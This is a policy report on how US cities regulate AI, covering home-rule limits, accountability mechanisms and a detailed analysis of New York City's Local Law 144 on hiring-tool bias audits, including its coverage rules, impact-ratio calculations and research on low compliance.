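# City AI Rules as Tests of Accountability: Hiring Audits, Procurement and Surveillance Ordinances

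## What a city can require of AI, and what its experience can show

City AI rules are the local laws, contract terms and internal orders that govern software for scoring people, recognising faces, forecasting events or helping officials make decisions. Cities in the United States adopted them partly because higher levels of government had not. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and cities working out their own approaches without a broad national law, and calls New York's 2021 law on hiring software the first of its kind in the country.

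A city can govern AI in three ways. It can regulate businesses within its limits, much as it licenses taxis and inspects kitchens. It can set conditions on what it buys. It can also give orders to its own departments, including the police. A rule for businesses binds even firms that never deal with the city government, while a purchase condition binds only vendors that want the contract, and an order to the police department binds only that department.

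Purchasing gives cities more influence over AI than one might expect. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), a comparison of federal, state and city uses of AI, found no city in its sample that develops complex AI systems entirely in-house, so most of these systems involve a vendor under contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026) identifies data as another source of influence. A city holds permits, maintenance logs and service requests, and its decisions about these records affect what anyone can model.

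US law treats a city differently when it buys than when it regulates, but the distinction can be hard to draw. In 2020 San Francisco required airlines at its airport to offer employees generous health insurance. The airlines had already agreed in their leases to follow the airport's employment standards, so the city argued that it was only setting terms as a landlord. The Ninth Circuit, in *Airlines for America v. City and County of San Francisco* (2023), started from the presumption that federal law does not usually override a government that buys services or manages property as a private party would. But the airport's director could fine an employer $1,000 a day per violation or employee, and the city could collect up to $100 per employee for each week without proper cover. Two of the three judges held that these penalties had the force of law and made San Francisco a regulator, which reopened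 the airlines' claim that federal law overrode the ordinance. The third judge thought they were at most a contractual penalty clause, perhaps an unenforceable one.

A city that writes AI terms into its contracts is therefore probably safest relying on the remedies any customer has, such as cancelling the deal. Federal funding further limits the terms a city can set. *Preemption By Procurement*, a law review article, traces how federal agencies have used a competitive bidding rule to block local conditions in transport projects that the federal government helps fund.

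### Powers on loan

None of the three powers belongs to a city outright. The US Constitution does not mention cities, and American courts have interpreted this to mean that each state decides what its cities may do. That control can extend to whether a city exists at all. A Pennsylvania law of 1906 let two neighbouring cities merge if a majority of their combined vote favoured it. Most voters in Allegheny, the smaller city, voted no, but Pittsburgh had more voters, so the merger passed and Allegheny ceased to exist as a city. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court let the merger stand on the ground that cities are subdivisions of the state and wholly under its legislature's control.

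*Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, follows the doctrine from there. In the nineteenth century, the Iowa judge John F. Dillon set out Dillon's Rule, under which a city has only the powers the state expressly granted, those that follow from the grant, and those indispensable to the city's purposes. Courts resolve any doubt about a power against the city. Reformers answered with "home rule", a grant of general authority to cities, usually in the state constitution. Home rule consists of initiative, which is the authority to act without first asking the state, and immunity, which is protection from the state undoing the act afterwards. A city can have one without much of the other.

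Early home rule gave cities both initiative (the power to legislate without specific state permission) and immunity (protection from state override), but only for "municipal affairs", a phrase that courts tended to read narrowly. In 1953 an association of cities published a model that offered wide initiative and very little immunity, and most home rule states now follow it. California, home to San Francisco and San José, keeps a version of the older form. Under New York's constitution, courts must read local powers generously. Neither state's approach gives cities much protection when the legislature clearly states its intent to override local law.

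Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. It is express when the statute says that cities may not act, and implied when a court concludes that state law leaves no room for the local rule. It is also common. In *Principles of Home Rule for the 21st Century*, Davidson, Briffault and colleagues (2020) counted at least twenty-five states that blocked local minimum wage laws, and described newer statutes that cut a city's funding or penalise its officials personally for keeping a forbidden rule. By late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center had tracked twelve bills in nine states to restrict local AI regulation, in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*.

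Of the three powers, regulating private firms is the most at risk of being overridden by the federal government. The Policing Project points out in *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* that the White House policy of December 2025 and March 2026, which seeks to override some state AI laws, expressly exempts a state's own purchases and use of AI. A city has no similar protection from its own state, which can override even the orders a council gives to its own police. European cities are in a similar position. Amsterdam, for example, is subject to both a national parliament and European Union law.

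### Six mechanisms

The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, in *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), collected more than forty policies from over twenty national and local governments and sorted them into eight kinds. Leaving aside non-binding principles and rights of appeal, the other six recur in many cities' requirements.

- An audit is a test or inspection of a system. A technical audit checks one hypothesis against inputs and outputs, for instance whether results differ by race. A regulatory audit is broader and measures the system against a legal or other standard.
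- A public register is a list of the algorithmic systems a government uses, with a description of each. Its purpose is to let people learn that a system exists and demand answers about it.
- A pre-deployment assessment is a review of a system's risks before anyone puts it to use.
- Approval by elected officials means that a council votes before an agency buys or uses a tool. A proposal in Austin, Texas, which Stateside Associates describe in *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance*, would also make the city publish a policy for each surveillance tool at least two weeks before the council takes it up.
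- Contract terms are promises that a vendor makes in order to sell to the city, about transparency or discrimination for example, with liability if it breaks them.
- A ban forbids a use altogether. A moratorium is a ban meant to lapse once safeguards exist.

Pre-deployment assessments and audits are less settled in practice than on paper. Proponents of the assessments originally imagined that the people affected by a system would help define its harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners found that by 2021, most of these assessments were self-assessments by agencies, which often did not publish them. Audits of government systems were still largely ad hoc.

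The same study uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability: someone who builds or uses a system has to answer for it to a forum, and the forum can impose consequences. Audits, registers and assessments mostly meet the first requirement. The second requires powers such as a council vote, a contract clause or a ban, which can stop a system. A city that keeps an excellent register but gives nobody the power to act on it meets only the first requirement.

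### Who enforces, and who slips away

There are three ways to make a rule bite, and a city can combine them.

The cheapest way for an agency to enforce a rule is to wait until somebody reports a violation. This works tolerably well for noise and restaurant hygiene, where the people affected know what happened. But people ranked low by software usually don't know the software exists, let alone that its owner skipped an audit.

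An agency can also investigate on its own initiative. It picks targets, demands records and compares what it finds with what the law requires. This doesn't depend on a complaint from the person harmed, but it needs staff, including some who can read a technical audit and notice what is missing from it.

The remaining way to enforce a rule is through private lawsuits, which don't depend on an agency's budget. The law gives injured people the right to sue, and lawyers look for cases. But plaintiffs still have to find out about the system and prove the breach, and businesses tend to fight this part of a bill hardest. Rules for a city's own departments are awkward to enforce for another reason, since the office that checks and the office being checked may both report to the same mayor.

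Evidence on any of these rules concerns uptake, enforcement or evasion. Uptake is about who did what the rule requires, and the evidence includes counts of published audits or registered systems. Enforcement is about who checked and what happened when they found a problem. Evasion includes both breaking the rule and lawfully arranging one's affairs so that it does not apply, which look alike from outside.

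The European Union's data protection law provides an example of the second kind. Some of its provisions cover only decisions that are "solely automated", so a company may fall outside them if an employee glances at each result and presses a button, even if the employee never disagrees with the machine. This could be evasion or the human oversight the law was meant to encourage, depending on how carefully the employee checks the results, which is difficult for outsiders to establish. Some gaps are unintentional. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners report substantial confusion inside public agencies about whether policies covered them, because the policies variously referred to "algorithms", "automated decision systems" and "data analytics".

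### Cities as laboratories

The usual argument for paying attention to small governments comes from a dissent in a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case about ice. Oklahoma had made the manufacture of ice a licensed business in 1925. When a man named Liebmann started building a plant in Oklahoma City without a licence, a licensed competitor sued to stop him, as the Court's *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories* recounts. The Court sided with Liebmann and struck down the licensing requirement. *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, from the Center for the Study of Federalism, quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent, which argued that a courageous state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". The majority's answer was that calling an unreasonable restriction experimental does not make it lawful.

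Brandeis's case for policy experiments was about states. Davidson and colleagues extend it to cities, arguing that new technology and social change hit cities first and hardest, and that local officials can fit policy to local needs. The argument has some merit, since one city's experience is enough for some findings. If a single employer exploits a gap in a law, that shows the gap exists, and the next legislature can close it. Showing that a law made hiring fairer or policing less intrusive is much harder, and cities are poorly equipped to do it.

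There are few cases, and fewer independent ones than a count of cities suggests. The American Civil Liberties Union circulates a model bill for council control of police surveillance, and ten cities that adopt versions of it have not run ten independent experiments. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that courts should spend less effort protecting the autonomy of states and more on setting ground rules for the political networks that compete through them. If they are right about where policy ideas come from, it is a mistake to picture a lone, courageous state developing policy by itself.

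There is also no control group, because nobody can observe New York in the same years without its hiring law, and both the software and the job market changed in the meantime. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, place policy experiments on a scale of rigour. By that measure, a city that passes an ordinance and watches what happens ranks near the bottom. They also list reasons why governments are reluctant to experiment, including that officials dislike risk and that a government that waits can learn from its neighbour without running its own experiment.

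Most US states and localities do not evaluate whether the federally funded programmes they run are effective, and they generally lack the technical capacity for rigorous evaluation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Experiment Stations to Accelerate State and Local Government Innovation*. Money is short as well, so a small enforcement office is unlikely to produce a good study of its own work.

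The last difficulty is that the cities selected themselves, which even perfect data would not fix. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used nearly perfect data from 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million American households. But predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated how well the programme worked in the next 101. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) found a similar problem in China's local policy trials since 1980. Most of the trials took place in favourable areas, and local politicians put in an effort that nobody could repeat when the policy went national.

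This bias is useful because it runs in one direction. The cities that wrote AI rules early were presumably keener than average to regulate AI, and some were also richer, so a rule that worked there may not work elsewhere. Failure in an early city is more worrying, because a less willing city would probably do worse. But early rules are also first attempts, and a rule can fail because of clumsy wording that the next city could easily fix.

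A low count of posted audits needs careful interpretation. Suppose a city orders landlords who screen tenants with scoring software to post a yearly audit online. The city has 1,000 large landlords, and a year later 20 of them have posted one. At least three different situations could produce that count.

| What happened | Landlords using the software | Landlords the rule covers | Audits posted | Share complying |
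|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few covered systems | 25 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak enforcement | 400 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Bad rule | 400 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

In the first story, hardly any landlords use the software, and most of those who do obey the rule. In the second, nobody checks, and landlords know it. In the third, the rule covers only software that decides alone, so 380 landlords have a clerk sign off on each score and are exempt. The city would leave the rule alone in the first case, hire inspectors in the second, and rewrite the definition in the third. American welfare reform raised a similar problem, and Brookings, in *Vigilance required in governmental laboratories*, asked how anyone would tell impossible goals managed well from reasonable goals managed poorly. The 20 postings don't show which story is true of the landlords. Someone has to find out from the other 980 what software they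 run and what the clerk does with the score.

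## New York's hiring audit law: who is covered and how bias is calculated

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software to have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the software. They may keep using the software regardless of what the audit finds.

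The bill dates from February 2020, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The council passed it on November 10, 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) set a starting date of January 1, 2023, which gave the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency that enforces the law, about a year to write detailed rules. DCWP published drafts in September and December 2022, held a hearing on each, and issued the final version in April 2023, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Enforcement was postponed too, first to April 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *United States of America*, and then to July 5, 2023.

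The council had left it to these rules to specify how much a tool must influence a decision before the law applies and what an auditor calculates.

### Which tools count

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" (AEDTs), which the statute defines as software derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The software must produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for jobs or promotions. Spreadsheets, calculators and junk mail filters don't count. When the law passed, the employment law firm Littler expected it to make a "broad swath" of hiring tools difficult or even infeasible to use.

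DCWP's rules made the law much narrower than that. Under them, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion in only three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer combines the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, including by a person.

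The City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a slide presentation for auditors, gives an example of each. Résumé software might decide by itself who gets an interview. It might produce a score that counts for more than the human reviewers' scores. Or people might pick ten applicants to interview and the software then remove those who are not a "good fit".

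The weighting test can cover one tool and exempt another that counts for more of the decision. If a tool's score counts for 30% of a decision and seven other criteria count for 10% each, the tool is an AEDT because no other criterion weighs as much. If the score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%, the tool is not an AEDT, and an even split also puts it outside the law. Coverage therefore depends more on how finely the employer divides its other criteria than on how much the software matters. The test also relies on stated weights, although an interviewer who has already seen the score may mark the candidate in line with it.

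The law firm Proskauer concluded from DCWP's draft rules that the law probably does not cover a tool whose output is neither the only factor nor the most significant one. DCWP kept this limit in the final rules but, as Proskauer noted, widened coverage by dropping the draft's requirement that developers refine the technique through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. A computer must still choose at least some of the inputs or their relative importance. A checklist on which a recruiter has set all the points by hand is therefore probably not an AEDT, however mechanically the employer applies it.

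DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that the law covers jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time, and fully remote jobs associated with an office there. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city. It protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees up for promotion. Software that searches a bank of résumés or chooses whom to invite to apply needs no audit, even though it may determine who hears about the job.

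The rules provide no procedure for asking DCWP whether a particular tool counts as an AEDT, so each employer decides for itself, an arrangement known as self-classification. DCWP advises employers to consult experts and keep records of every electronic tool they use in hiring and how they use it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) similarly tells the law firm's clients to inventory their AEDTs.

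### What the employer owes

An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) if more than a year has passed since the tool's last bias audit. The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for meeting this requirement, though a vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers.

DCWP neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. The rules describe an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement, and disqualify anyone who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, at any point during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A former employee of the vendor who was never involved with the tool could apparently qualify, even if they left just before the audit.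 The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since DCWP lets vendors hire auditors for their own tools. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the web page for the draft rules, a member of the public objected to the lack of oversight of auditors, pointing out that in finance, auditors are regulated as well as the firms they audit because they have commercial interests of their own.

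The employer must post a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to it, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, and their rates and ratios. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

At least ten business days before using an AEDT on applicants who live in the city, an employer must notify them that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a single year, asked DCWP to exempt health care from the rules, arguing that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. But DCWP accepts a general notice on the employer's website that need not mention any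 particular job, so an employer can post it once and wait ten business days once. This removes most of the delay, but probably also makes the notice much less useful to applicants.

The statute also requires the notice to let a candidate request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rules the employer does not have to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Every day of using a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that did this on 250 days could owe up to $374,000. Failures to give notice carry additional penalties. The statute preserves candidates' existing rights to sue, and DCWP refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

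### The ratio

The central number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor first finds each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or scoring rate if it scores them.

- Selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied
- Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group that does best

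Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1, as it always is for the group with the highest selection rate, and the women's is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8.

That figure is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78. With groups this small, chance alone could explain the gap. Even if the tool gave men and women the same odds of advancing, their rates would differ by ten points or more about one time in six.

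New York did not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. The final rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in the sample, but an employer that posted these results would have met the audit requirement. The employer might still have broken anti-discrimination law, which applies separately.

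The same sample shows why auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

The federal basis for these calculations is weakening. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sent the White House its own plan to rescind them for review. These federal actions do not change New York's formula, which DCWP wrote into the city's own rules.

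The choice of groups is more open to challenge because the statute doesn't list them. It refers to the categories that employers must report to the EEOC on the EEO-1 form, which covers sex, race and ethnicity. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending that requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). If the proposal becomes final, an employer could argue that the city's law refers to categories that no longer exist. A court might well reject that argument, and the council could remove the ambiguity by writing the categories into the law.

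### Whose data

An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants or employees. The records may come from one employer or from several that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling makes audits cheaper and samples larger, but it can hide what happens at a particular employer. Suppose a large company contributes data on 900 men and 900 women, and the tool advances half of each group. A small company contributes data on 100 men and 100 women, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 20 of the women. The small company's own ratio is 0.4, but in the pooled data the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, so both companies can post a ratio of 0.94. Companies can pool their data this way even if they are hiring for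 different kinds of jobs.

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that is not historical. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, so both are largely up to the auditor. In one of DCWP's examples, however, an employer with three years of sufficient records may not use test data.

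The rules do not limit the age or geographical origin of historical data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect that the data in some published audits did not come from New York, based on the population breakdowns. They recommend using only data from the past twelve months and from hiring relevant to the city. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits.

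Auditors may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, an option DCWP added in the final rules. In a DCWP sample audit with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is that of Native American or Alaska Native women, at 0.79. Because there are only 17 of them, less than 1% of the data, an auditor could leave out the one ratio that the four-fifths rule would flag. There is a reasonable statistical argument for doing so, since one more successful woman in the group would have raised the ratio to about 0.9.

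But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to measure reliably. In the "culture fit" sample, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate of any group. If the fourth had too, nearly every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, by contrast, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate.

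Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the 2% option because it removes groups that the law is meant to protect. The rules soften this effect by requiring the summary to include a justification for each exclusion and the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

### Scores, and the trouble with the median

Many tools score applicants and let the employer decide how far down the ranking to go. DCWP's first draft would have had auditors compare the groups' average scores, which was a bad idea because the result depends on where the scale starts. If one group averages 60 and another 50, the ratio is 0.83. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 0.94, although nobody's rank has changed. In December 2022, DCWP switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

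This solves the problem of scale, but employers with many applicants don't hire the top half. NYU Langone had about 29 applications for every position, and with that much competition, hiring depends on who comes near the top.

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 applicants, and 100 in each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews the 40 highest scorers, 30 from group A and 10 from group B, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

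This result can occur even when both groups have bell-shaped score distributions with an average of 50, if the standard deviation is about 16 points for group A and 10 for group B. A larger share of group A then scores at each end of the scale, so which group is selected at a lower rate depends on where the employer sets the cutoff score.

| Who advances | Group A | Group B | Ratio for the group that does worse |
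|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Top 40 | 30 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0.33 (group B) |
| All but the bottom 40 | 170 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 0.89 (group A) |

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, made this criticism in general form. They constructed pairs of groups with equal averages and medians but different distributions, and showed that both of DCWP's measures could indicate perfect fairness while most actual cutoffs favoured one group. They worked for Holistic AI, an audit firm with a commercial interest in more elaborate audits, but their mathematical result holds regardless. The example of the 40 interviews shows that the gap can be large. Holistic AI also warned DCWP in January 2023 that some score distributions could make the measure misleading, but DCWP kept the median.

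How serious this problem is depends on which formula the auditor uses. If the auditor knows that the employer interviews the top 40, it can treat the tool as one that selects people, calculate selection rates and find the 0.33. Filippi and colleagues agree that this is better when the cutoff is known. But the rules don't clearly require it, because they prescribe the median calculation for any tool that scores candidates. An auditor working for a vendor may also have no single cutoff to use, since each customer sets its own. The criticism is therefore most serious for pooled audits of scoring tools.

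The median measure performed better on their real hiring data than on their constructed examples. The data covered 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and passed everyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. For each model, they compared the median measure with the ratio at the company's actual cutoff, once for gender and once for ethnicity. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the two measures agreed on which groups fell below 0.8. The median measure missed a problem in three of the other cases and raised a false alarm in the fourth. One miss was a matter of rounding, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the cutoff. The other two concerned candidates of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio in one model was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff.

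This was an easy test for the median, because a cutoff in the middle of the scale is likely to fall near the middle of the candidates. A company that interviewed only one applicant in ten could see much larger differences, but the data can't show how often that happens.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the other gives the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For group B in the example, with bell-shaped scores, the first comes to about 0.81 and the second to about 0.67. With the 0.8 threshold they suggest, the averaged measure would narrowly fail to flag the problem, because it counts lenient cutoffs, which this employer would never use, as heavily as strict ones. They anticipate this and let auditors give likely cutoffs more weight, but then the auditor again needs to know how employers use the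 scores. A simpler fix would be to report the ordinary ratio for the top half, quarter and tenth.

The median measure also works poorly with coarse scales. If a tool gives one to three stars and 60% of applicants receive three, the median is three stars and nobody scores above it. Every scoring rate is then zero, so the impact ratio is undefined.

### What the number leaves out

The audit does not cover age or disability, because neither is a category on the federal form. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, names disability in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the factors on which automated hiring tools can shut out qualified workers. An employer could post excellent ratios for a video interview tool that marks down everyone with a speech impairment and still comply with the audit requirement.

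Applicants who don't state their sex or race are left out of the calculations too. DCWP forbids auditors from guessing these, by software or otherwise, so the summary gives only the number of people whose category is unknown. The larger of DCWP's samples lists 250, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The rules set no limit on this number.

The impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose at random would score close to 1 with a large enough sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino argue that equal ratios do not establish fair treatment of individuals, and that an audit of the tool does not cover the decisions people make afterwards, including who gets the job.

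They nevertheless see why the city chose this measure. To check whether a tool is equally accurate for men and women, an auditor needs to know which applicants would have done the job well, and nobody knows that about the people the employer rejected. An impact ratio requires only the tool's results and the applicants' categories. Outsiders can check the division because employers must publish the counts and rates behind it, and auditors can't quietly substitute a more flattering measure because they must all report the same ratio. The city could add two or three stricter cutoffs without losing these advantages, but they would be harder to keep with a measure that averages over all cutoffs, since readers could not recalculate it from a short table.

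Local Law 144 does not require audits of the human screening that hiring software replaces. One commenter on the draft rules urged DCWP to remember how bad that screening is, saying that a recruiter scans a résumé for ten seconds, makes a yes-or-no decision on instinct, and leaves no record of the reasons.

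## New York's hiring audit law in practice: compliance, avoidance and enforcement

Few employers have posted audits under Local Law 144, and nobody knows how many should have. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides the best early count. About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for a bias audit summary and a notice telling applicants that the employer uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

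The 5% is a share of all the employers the students checked, including any the law doesn't cover, so it is not a compliance rate. Surveys suggest that AI use in recruitment is widespread and growing fast, but Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for the share of employers that use AEDTs.

### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues call this problem null compliance. A missing audit cannot show a violation, because the employer may have judged its tool to be outside the law. They note that the term describes what the public knows. Each employer is still either obeying the law or breaking it, but an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

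They list seven reasons a search might find nothing. Some are innocent and some are violations, at least on a plain reading of the city's rules.

| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it is wrong |
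| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds the results to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

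Anyone with the power to demand records could place most employers in the right row fairly quickly by asking what software they run and what their recruiters do with its output. The students could not demand records, and applicants can't either.

This is a serious weakness because the law sets no pass mark and depends on applicants to act on the audits. Its designers hoped that job seekers would read the audits and avoid the worst employers, and that employers and vendors would improve their tools to protect their reputations. But Wright and colleagues found that even where the documents existed, they were of little use to ordinary job seekers because they were hard to find and understand. Employers put them in different parts of their websites, and the city keeps no central collection.

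### How employers stay outside the law

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations to people working with the law and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of an automated employment decision tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

That conclusion is not quantified, and the interviewees were not a random sample. Groves and colleagues found them through published audits, personal contacts and referrals, and some auditors who had published audits declined to take part. Audit firms also lose business when a definition is narrow, so they have a reason to complain about it. Some of the researchers had also taken a position, since they belonged to civil society organisations that commented on the draft rules. Still, auditors are among the few people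 who hear employers explain why they don't need an audit, and what they reported fits the students' low count.

The easiest lawful way for an employer to avoid the audit is to keep the software and give a person's judgement more weight. Groves and colleagues knew of no product that fully replaces human decisions in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depends on whether a tool "substantially assists" the people who make them. That depends on the employer's procedures, so nobody can determine it by examining the software. Two companies can use the same model from the same vendor and have different legal obligations. As Wright and colleagues point out, an applicant to both would have the protection of an audit at only one.

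Employers can also avoid the audit by no longer using the tool. This might be a success for the law if the tool was biased, or a failure if the recruiters who replaced it were more biased. Neither study could count these cases, because outsiders can't distinguish an employer that stopped using a tool from one that never had one.

Employers can also decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover their tool. An employer files nothing when it does this, and there is no formal procedure for anyone to challenge the decision. An employer that decides wrongly is breaking the law, perhaps in good faith, and will probably never find out.

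Employers have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't cover their hiring tools. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They note that a discrimination case brought by federal regulators or private plaintiffs can cost much more, and that a published audit with a low impact ratio could help start one. No federal agency has promised leniency to employers that publish their audits. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the city would count fines per audit or per candidate. Counting per candidate would increase the potential fines drastically, but this would influence only employers that expect the city to enforce the law.

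These incentives also affect which audits the public sees. Employers lose little by posting good results, but those that expect bad results have a strong incentive to conclude that their tools are exempt. Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. They suggest that employers' discretion over whether to publish may explain the high figure. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how fair hiring software in New York is.

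### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers, two of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours searching employers' career pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 separate audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

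Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted a hiring audit. Gerchick and colleagues compare this with an industry estimate that over 98% of them use applicant tracking software. The comparison is suggestive, but 98% is not the share the law covers, because some tracking software does little more than store applications and some of the companies may not have hired in New York.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure and the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above that level can both be true because each audit reports many ratios. An audit that covers every required category has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each audit left out a few small groups and reported 20 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one below that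 level. This is only a rough check because real ratios are not independent.

It also shows why one low ratio is weak evidence against a tool. With so many comparisons, some involving very small groups, a few ratios will be low by chance. The pattern across audits is more informative. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of White applicants, and the rest followed no clear pattern.

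Many of the audits were poor evidence of whether a tool was biased, often without breaking a rule. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real records. In some of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough invented applicants, about half of each group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 however the real tool treats people. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. An employer could probably post such an audit and still satisfy DCWP's rules.

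The law allows auditors to pool real records from different employers, so Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to contain results from the same underlying calculations. Pooling may well explain this.

Groves and colleagues found that auditors had great trouble getting data from both employers and vendors. Most employers lease their tools from the vendors that built the models, but the city placed the duties on employers alone, largely because many vendors are based outside New York. An auditor can therefore end up needing the cooperation of a company that has no duties under the law.

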